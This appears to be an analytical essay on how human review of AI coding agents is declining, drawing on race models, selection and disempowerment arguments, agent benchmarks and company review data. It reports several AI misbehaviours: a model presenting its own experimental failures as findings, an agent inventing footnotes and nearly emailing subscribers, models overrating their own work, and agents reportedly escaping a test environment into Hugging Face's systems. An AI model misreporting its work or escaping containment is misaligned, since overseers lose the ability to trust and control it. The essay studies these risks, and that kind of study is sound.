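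When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety does, and a leader that gets too far ahead pauses. When risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

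Pacing is worthwhile for firms only if the risk of disaster outweighs the growth they give up. Suppose two firms racing together would increase their profits by 10% a year, and safety improves at 60% of full speed. Pacing at that speed would reduce their growth by four percentage points, so the effective risk of disaster must be at least 4% a year for pacing to be worth as much as racing. This calculation leaves out any harm that doesn't affect the firms' profits, even the deaths of their customers. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they considered others' losses.

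The two models differ on whether seeing a rival's progress encourages restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the one-off race, seeing a rival's progress only shows a team how much danger it must accept to win. Choices about code review look more like the repeated game, since a firm makes them every day and can reverse them. But pacing depends on the threat of a disaster that would hurt every firm, and an ordinary breach at one software company hurts that company and its customers while its rival carries on. The shared risk from such errors is close to zero, and restraint breaks down when shared risk is that low.

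### Selection for agents that need less control

Review could also decline without any firm deciding that it should. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will act on AI systems because they differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. In a fictional scenario from the paper, people check AI output carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without needing to make a correction. Companies that resist this change lose out to competitors. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to have weaker constraints and eventually to be selfish, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at people's expense.

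The cost argument alone supports the claim about checks. Teams will tend to copy a set-up that ships sooner, and an agent that never stops for approval ships sooner. This kind of selection can favour an agent that only looks reliable, a possibility Hendrycks also raises. When disasters are rare, months without a correction are weak evidence of reliability.

The argument implies that unreviewed agents will gain share, but not how quickly. If they start with 10% of the work and the ratio of unreviewed to reviewed work grows by 10% each quarter, they take more than 11 years to reach 90%. At 50% a quarter, they take less than three. Laws, customers and the agents could change over 11 years.

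Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. They argue that as long as people decide which AI systems to copy and release, AI evolves more like a domestic animal than a wild one. They also dispute that competition must erode safety. Airlines competed fiercely while flying became much safer, because passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards and accidents brought ruinous costs. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

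This is a good answer to the prediction of selfish machines, but it does little to weaken the prediction about oversight. Like a breeder, a firm gets what it selects for, and one that selects for cheap, fast code may get agents that are perfectly obedient but run without supervision. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. The airline example also depends on customers punishing failures and companies paying for them, the same conditions that rescued the two competing firms. Plane crashes are widely reported, but customers may never learn that their data leaked or which unread code change caused the leak.

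The debate has continued this year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where three researchers warned about "evolvable AI". In a follow-up, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry maintains that current systems have no drives of their own and supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. One reader objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident shows that agents can escape control without having evolved to do so, but not that selection is making them selfish.

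### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from single firms to whole societies. It argues that people keep the economy, culture and governments roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer need people, and deliberate acts have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. Losing influence in one system then weakens people's influence in the others, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

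In software, the second kind of influence exists when a company needs engineers to write every line, because they understand the product and can refuse to build something harmful. The company loses that restraint once agents write and approve everything, even if every agent does exactly what the managers ask. The review formula and the two-firm game both omit this loss because they count only the errors that a reviewer catches.

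In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most direct reply, Tom Davidson argues that people would still own the capital when their labour had lost its value, so income would flow to the owners. Most people might lose influence to other people, but everyone would probably lose it only if AI systems pursued aims that their owners didn't share. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control, and capable AI advisers to warn them. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be an improvement, and that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

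The point about cooperation is persuasive for a small number of leaders who deal with each other repeatedly. It applies poorly to code review, because every company that writes software decides for itself whether to keep it. Davidson's best case for the disempowerment argument has about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their products, so competition overwhelms the few that want to hold back. Davidson's point about ownership also does little to help outsiders, since the owners of a firm that drops review may do well while its customers bear the losses.

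Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also organise, resist and change their minds, and these reactions can slow or reverse a trend. For example, a widely reported breach caused by unread code might lead customers to demand proof of review, which would increase the firm's own losses from errors and make reviewers more valuable to it. Jedlička shows that the model omits such reactions, but not that they would be strong enough or come in time. They also depend on somebody tracing the harm back to the missing review, which is hardest when the losses are small and spread across many customers.

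## Tests of coding agents, and how far the chess comparison carries over

The value of a review depends on how often agents make mistakes and on what a person could add. A chess centaur, a human playing with an engine's help, could measure the human's contribution by playing against an unaided engine. Software has no such contest, so much of the evidence about late-2026 agents comes from tests of whether an agent working alone can do a real job well enough for an employer to accept the result.

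### Real jobs, done without help

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

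Epoch had explained its method in October, when it tested earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. The score is the share of marking-scheme items that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

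A model that scores 65% still fails the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who knew how the experiment worked could have corrected this quickly, but someone who read only the conclusions would have been misled.

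The November tests found similar weaknesses in judgement. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better on narrower work, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain. Scores are also rising quickly, from an average of 65% for Fable 5.1 in October to 82% for its successor in November, if the two rounds are comparable. The remaining 18% probably includes the hardest items, though, so a similar gain may take longer next time.

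Only part of Epoch's work is programming, and coding was one of the things the models did best. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) provides a more direct test, using private code licensed from real companies. The tasks include fixing billing, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. The highest-ranked agent, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark covers 640 runs across eight set-ups, an average of eight attempts per task for each set-up, but it has only ten tasks, so the score could change a lot if the tasks were different.

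The figure is lower for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. Its 240 projects include web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, animation and audio. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began and on 16.1% eight months later. Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, and Anthropic has released two stronger versions since.

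These results suggest that people still have output value on a large share of whole jobs, but they don't measure that value because they leave out the effort of correcting the agent's work. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that so many small errors remained that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho was useful in that case, but working with the agent would have gained him little over working alone.

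Hong also found that models ranked their own output above better human work. This is a problem for any plan to replace the human reviewer with another copy of the agent, because a model that ranks its own cluttered chart above a clear one will not return it for revision. However, the finding concerns quality, and a model that judges quality poorly might still detect a security hole in its own code.

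### What the 88% figure can mean

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI was already writing most of its production code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written…* puts the share across Google at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, with human developers reviewing the code. Both figures can be true because an agent can write all the code for a change even when a person redirects it halfway through.

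"Steer or contribute" covers very different amounts of work. Suppose people steer 88 of the 100 changes on each of two teams. On one team, a developer spends an hour on each of the 88 and redesigns half of them. On the other, a developer types one sentence per change, such as "use the existing date function". Both teams would report 88%, though the first spends 88 hours steering and the second perhaps one. The figure could stay at 88% for years while the human contribution shrank to almost nothing.

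It's also difficult to know whether a change needed a person, because records can show that someone intervened but not what the agent would have produced otherwise. Some interventions probably made the code worse, as some chess players' overrides did. DeepMind could test whether steering helped by withholding it from a random sample of low-risk changes and having engineers grade steered and unsteered changes without knowing which had been steered.

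The other 12% don't show that oversight has ended there either. Someone may have carefully read a change that needed no steering and found nothing wrong with it.

### Judging which work is worth doing

If agents do more of the programming, people may contribute mainly by choosing what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that kind of judgement with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Models have to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. An experienced researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Fable 5.

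A score of 60% on 92 pairs means about 55 right answers. Guessing would score 50% on average, and would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. So Fable 5 probably had some ability to judge proposals, but not much.

Newer models have not improved on it. In November Sarah Wang reran the benchmark and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the rerun doesn't establish that models are getting worse at this. But it gives no sign of the steady improvement models have shown in programming.

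TASTE measures agreement with experts, but experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, and nobody carried out all 184 proposals to check. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. A product manager choosing what to build next has more time and can ask customers, and an agent with the same access might do better too. The benchmark is still some of the best evidence that skill at doing work and skill at choosing it can improve at very different rates.

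### METR's trials of developers

The best-known experiment on programmers and AI is now mostly of historical interest. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower (95% CI 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

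METR started a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR was also having trouble running the experiment because many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld some from the study. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the real speed-up was larger and began redesigning the study.

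Within a year, the tools had probably gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up, and the developers had become unwilling to work without them. If no one will work without AI, researchers lose their comparison group.

Both trials tested whether AI improves a person's work. To learn whether a person improves an agent's work, which is the question for oversight, a trial needs a third group of tasks that agents do alone. CentaurEval had all three groups and found that people helped, but it used mid-2025 agents and tasks chosen because agents failed them. In METR's first trial, experienced developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so developers could easily misjudge how much they are adding to an agent's work.

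### Whether software's centaur period has begun

Amodei applied the chess comparison to software and said that the phase in which human engineers still contribute may be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

Marmorstein (2026), in *Software's Centaur Era*, argues that software has not entered its centaur period yet. The essay opens with a joke set in 2030, when AI has replaced all knowledge work. The narrator tells an agent with access to his bank account to keep making money. He is tempted to suggest a problem for it to work on but resists, because his input would lower his expected return. Then he leaves for his side job doing errands and odd jobs.

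The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "centaur period" can mean two things. If it means any time when a person and a machine together beat either one alone, software is in it now. The chess figure of 9 to 12 years uses a stricter meaning, counting only from when engines had overtaken the best players. The equivalent starting point in software is when an agent can do the whole job better than a good engineer. Epoch's results suggest that this hasn't happened for open-ended work, though it may well have happened for small, well-specified programming tasks. It is therefore a mistake to apply the chess figure by counting ten years from the release of the first coding agents.

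In 2018, Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that partnerships between humans and machines are short-lived, in a comment that avturchin reposted. The ten-year limit on every such partnership comes from avturchin's title. Branwen's comment gives two precedents. He wrote that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade" and would have been shorter if anyone had researched computer chess seriously after Deep Blue's victory. In Go, he wrote, it lasted a year at best. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016 after misjudging a position, and a champion working with it might have caught such errors. Its successors soon played so far above human level that Branwen doubted a human partner could do anything but harm.

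A reader objected that we can learn little about the rest of human life from bounded games in which both sides can see everything. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should not then have written books generalizing from chess while they liked its lesson. His criticism of them is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally to using chess in 2013 as evidence that partnerships would last and to using it now as evidence that they will be brief.

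Branwen's point about research effort is harder to dismiss. Hobbyists and small companies improved chess engines for years, whereas AI companies have an enormous incentive to automate programming and will spend heavily to shorten any period in which human oversight still improves the work of coding agents. Ho reports about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with a median pay of $133,000, which implies wages of very roughly $225 billion a year, compared with about $25 billion for writing jobs by the same calculation.

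*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay from the ACS research group, is based mostly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. It divides a field's history into a human period, a "cyborg" period in which teams of people and machines beat either alone, and an AI period in which the human contribution is "negligible to negative". It placed programming in the cyborg period and high-level decisions about organisations in the human period. It predicts that the length of the cyborg period will differ between fields. Some fields might skip it, and some might never reach the AI period.

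The essay also suggests that fields may be too broad a unit, and the test results support this. One engineer's week could include making a chart, making a billing change and choosing a research project. Agents have handled the first, sometimes manage the second and are close to guessing on the third. So people are likely to lose their output value at different times for different parts of the job. Ho expects to move to whatever the models still can't do, and thinks this could continue for longer than most forecasts of job automation assume.

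A comment on *Cyborg Periods* proposes a test for which period a task is in. A buyer divides $1,000 for a project between people and AI in whatever way gives the best result. In the cyborg period, some of the money goes to each, and would still do so if either became ten times more expensive. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, because moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. StrongDM forbids people to read its code but employs them to write specifications, so it in effect treats these two tasks as being in different periods. However, the best result for the buyer may not account for harm to others.

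### Where software differs from chess

The goal in chess is always checkmate, so nobody has to work out what the engine should aim for. Software teams often discover what they want only after seeing a version they don't want. This keeps people useful for longer than in chess, because an agent can write flawless code for the wrong product. The Epoch results fit this, since models did well when someone had defined the task clearly and badly when they had to infer what was wanted from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information even though it had plenty of examples to follow.

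The benefit goes mainly to whoever decides what to build, and little of it goes to a developer whose job is to read finished changes. The person who knows what the customer wants may not be a programmer. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* notes that people's preferences would remain valuable even if AI did everything else, but is unsure whether to call that a partnership. Someone who rejects a bad result can improve the product without helping to build it.

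A chess game automatically produces a result, so engines could improve by playing millions of games against themselves, and tournaments could show when their human partners stopped helping. Software tests also produce results automatically, but only for the behaviour that somebody thought to test. In February, Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild a website that simulates the economic effects of AI. It produced a working site with graphs and adjustable settings, which would have passed a test that checked only whether the page loaded, but the site's predictions differed greatly from those of the original model.

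Humans stay useful for longer when no test can give a verdict on the work, because companies find it harder to train models on qualities they can't score. Ho gives this difficulty as one reason to expect slower progress in writing than in coding. The effect should be weakest where a complete test exists, for example when an agent translates a program into another language and can compare the outputs of the two versions. This work closely resembles chess, and people may add nothing to it within a few years.

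But because coding has no clear win or loss, it is also harder to see when human edits stop improving an agent's work. A firm might keep a developer whose edits have been making the code worse for a year, or dismiss one whose corrections were preventing serious mistakes, and it would have no tournament results to reveal either error.

A mistake in software, unlike one in chess, can harm outsiders. This keeps a person useful as a check for longer, possibly long after they stop improving the product. Ho's third test gives a small example. He asked a ChatGPT agent to copy an article into Epoch's newsletter, and it invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't press it, and Ho was there to step in. He only had to know that the article wasn't ready to be useful at that moment, even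 if the agent could write better than he could.

The chess comparison misleads most here. In chess, a centaur has no value once the human stops improving the play, so players had no reason to keep one. In software, a person who no longer improves the output might still prevent harm. Harm to outsiders does not make a firm keep the person, though, because the firm may bear only a small part of the loss. The period in which a human check is worth having could therefore outlast the period in which someone will pay for it by years. An agent that catches more of the dangerous changes than a person does would shorten both periods.

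Software has no known equivalent of the draws that can hide a person's contribution in correspondence chess. A program can always run faster, resist more attacks or do something new, so a good idea from a person can still improve the product after the agent has become very capable. To that extent, people stay useful for longer.

It also removes a protection that weak partners have in chess, where a slight misjudgement usually still ends in a draw. In software, money spent on a person could instead buy more agents, which could attempt the same change several times and test each version. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* guessed that in chess, extra hardware could already replace what the best human adds. If that becomes true of programming, an hour of human delay will become more expensive as agents improve.

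The missing ceiling therefore probably shortens the period for reading and editing code, because a reviewer's small corrections have to be worth more than what the agents could have built while they waited. It probably lengthens the period for choosing a direction, because one good decision about what to build can take an afternoon and affect everything the agents produce for the next year, at least until a model can make such choices better than chance.

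## Company records of code output and review

One company's records show how review changed as agents made human delay a bigger drawback. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers asking them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The company put no limit on their spending on AI coding tools.

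The company took ten months to reach the target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. About 90% of the pull requests in April 2026 carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

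AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

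### How the reviewers kept up

Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. At this company, total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company handled the extra work mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before the target | By April 2026 |
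|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it was handling 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase.

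By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the median reviewer still wrote comments on only about three a month, while approving about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and most of the extra pull requests got either an approval without comment or no human review.

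Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This makes it less likely that reviewers had begun approving pull requests without comment because the AI's code was better. A reviewer can, however, read code carefully and still approve it without comment.

Careful review did not get faster. At the worst point in 2025, one merged pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, though this figure later fell. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase in output. The average pull request moved faster because fewer had to wait for a careful reviewer. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval,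 so they could merge without a second person reading them.

This company had set a target only for output, yet after ten months about a third of its changes had no human review. It judged success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the decline in review. By contrast, StrongDM ended human code review with an explicit rule, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made it optional. He et al. recommend that firms also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

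### What a stable revert rate can miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Within a week of merging one, a developer was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other changes. But the developer was also almost five points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes came more from developers being busier than from faults in the AI-written changes.

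This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also means the company saw little harm from reviewing less, and under the review formula a firm in that position has little reason to review more.

The evidence is much weaker on slow or hidden faults, because someone has to notice a fault before they can revert it. A change that lets strangers read customers' records may otherwise work normally. Code that is needlessly hard to understand makes later changes slower and riskier, but nobody has a reason to revert it. Slow faults also had little time to appear, because the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026.

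Developers may also repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. After allowing for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of that difference may come from AI tools giving changes clearer titles, which made fixes easier to identify. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

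Rare dangerous changes would barely affect the revert rate, even if developers found and reverted all of them. The company labelled about 59,000 pull requests as AI-written. If one in 2,000 were dangerous, as in the earlier invented example, about 30 of them would be. Doubling that rate would add another 30 and raise the share of changes that need reverting by 0.05 percentage points, which would be almost impossible to detect. A stable revert rate is therefore some evidence about ordinary mistakes, but almost no evidence about the rare ones that give a human check most of its value.

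### Review in open-source projects

The company was unusually keen on AI, so other organisations may not have gone as far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI, and measured the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a person other than the author. That share stayed at about 80% from early 2024 onward for changes with no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of it.

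The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people probably caused it. Among heavy users of agents, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who they are or which projects they work on. Those factors are less likely to explain the further fall of at least 20 points.

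At the company, as in the open-source projects, the volume of work that people have to review seems to matter more than whether AI wrote a particular change. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. Human review may have held up better in the open-source projects because only 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI by the end, although that figure misses any AI use that left no trace.

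### Machine reviewers

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that by March 2026 Copilot was doing more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Its use had grown tenfold in about a year, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Winaero's *Microsoft expands use of AI in code reviews* reported that an AI reviewer covered up to 90% of pull requests inside Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft and GitHub benefit from making the tool look popular, but these figures are consistent with the 84% coverage that He and colleagues measured independently at their company.

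GitHub's figure of one in five reviews doesn't measure the share of changes that had no human reader, because a pull request can have several reviews and the figure leaves out other companies' machine reviewers. Figures from He and colleagues give a better idea of the overlap between human and machine review. In their data, 84% of pull requests got a machine review and 68% got a human one, so at least 52% had both, and between 16% and 32% had only a machine review.

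People can also ignore a machine's review. In April, GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) announced that administrators could distinguish developers who interact with Copilot's reviews from those who only receive them. GitHub illustrates the difference with a firm where Copilot covers every repository but only 60% of users engage with its reviews. Before the change, a firm could have counted both groups as users of machine review.

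Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub says avoids distracting developers with trivial points. A review without comments may mean that the code is sound or that Copilot missed a problem, and a person's approval without comments is just as ambiguous. GitHub tracks whether developers fix the issues Copilot raises before merging, but this doesn't measure the issues Copilot missed.

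### Why more code has not meant as many more releases

If people are the bottleneck, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were probably using it privately.

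The table shows the effects about five to seven months after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while the agents in the last column write and edit code while the developer follows along. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a numbered version that the developer publishes.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
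| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

In the paper's best-known result, commits rise by about 180% and releases by only 30%. The commit figure adds up the effects of autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work unattended. The release figure leaves out unattended agents because Demirer and colleagues could not measure their effect on releases. Without unattended agents, commits rise by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

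Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If one stage's output grows by a factor of A and people put in no more effort, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

This formula is fitted to the autocomplete results. Doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 43%, and even unlimited output raises it by only 59%. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, implies that unlimited free code would increase releases by less than 10%. Supervised agents increased releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later stages.

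The model assumes that human review is necessary, so it can't show that it is. It gives no value to AI output that a person hasn't reviewed, unless AI has fully automated that stage. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive.

Code review can explain only part of the gap between growth in code and growth in releases. With supervised agents, lines of code grew to 8.4 times their earlier level and releases to 1.2 times, a sevenfold difference. A fivefold difference already existed when developers opened their pull requests, before a colleague would normally review the code. Some of that early difference must come from agents writing long-winded code, and some may come from developers checking or discarding it themselves. The remaining factor of about 1.4 covers everything between opening a pull request and publishing a release, including review, testing,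 combining changes and waiting for a suitable release date.

Review explains even less about what happened in the app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% over 2025. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

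All of these apps had already been released, so a shortage of reviewers can't have stopped people from downloading them. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the extra apps may be worse, or that they compete for limited attention. Users may also need more time to find them than the data cover. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, for which downloads would be a poor measure of success.

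The company that doubled its output provides stronger evidence that review was a constraint, because it kept merging more code partly by letting more changes bypass careful reviewers. He and colleagues showed that a company can loosen this constraint, but they counted pull requests, not releases or satisfied customers, so it is unclear whether customers got twice as much useful software.

### Letting agents act without asking

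People also approve fewer individual actions while an agent works. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic reported that nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run automatically, and that this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

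The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which more experienced users gave the agent more freedom but did not interrupt it much more often. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study in The Greek Courier, reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It adds that users had to approve each action by default at the time, so some of the trend may reflect people changing a setting that never suited them.

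Fewer interventions can mean better or worse oversight. If the agent's mistakes fell by half while interventions fell by 39%, people were stepping in more often per mistake. If the agent made as many mistakes as before, people were missing more of them. As with DeepMind's 88%, counting the interventions doesn't show what they achieved. Someone who approves each command may also understand less of the work than someone who lets the agent run and stops it twice for good reasons.

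Anthropic's main evidence that approvals did little good comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused less often as they tired of the prompts, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

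The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted every user dozens of times. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Even if real developers were several times more careful, they would still have caught fewer of the dangerous commands than the classifier did.

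Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

Without the classifier, some firms would probably have had no check at all. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were leading engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Some of those actions were probably false alarms, but software now checks commands that the engineers had stopped checking.

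At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, two other firms that use the classifier, engineers no longer approve an agent's actions during a run but still review the finished pull requests. That may be a good trade if they read the pull requests carefully, although a review at the end can't restore data that an agent has already deleted. Anthropic reports that business users who adopt the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests, so some of the attention they save on approval prompts has to go into reading the extra code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers left written comments on only about a fifth of changes once output had doubled.

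## Studies of how developers supervise agents and keep their skills

A record of approvals can't show what a developer looked at before approving, so researchers have interviewed developers and watched them work with agents. These developers put a lot of effort into planning the work and checking the result, but varied widely in how much of the code they read. Other researchers have tested whether people who work with agents still understand the code well enough to supervise them.

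### From five stages of supervision to seven

Starting in the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described how people supervise automated machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. He divided the job into five stages: the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it as it runs, intervenes when something needs to change, and learns from the result before planning again.

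Park and colleagues adapted these stages to coding agents. After watching each of their 19 developers supervise an agent, they asked the developer to draw a diagram of the process. The diagrams and observations led them to seven stages:

| Sheridan's stage | Stages for coding agents | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The written plan is also the agent's first instruction |
| Teach | Teach | Teaching now means telling the agent how to correct finished work |
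| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers often leave a running agent alone and check the result afterwards |
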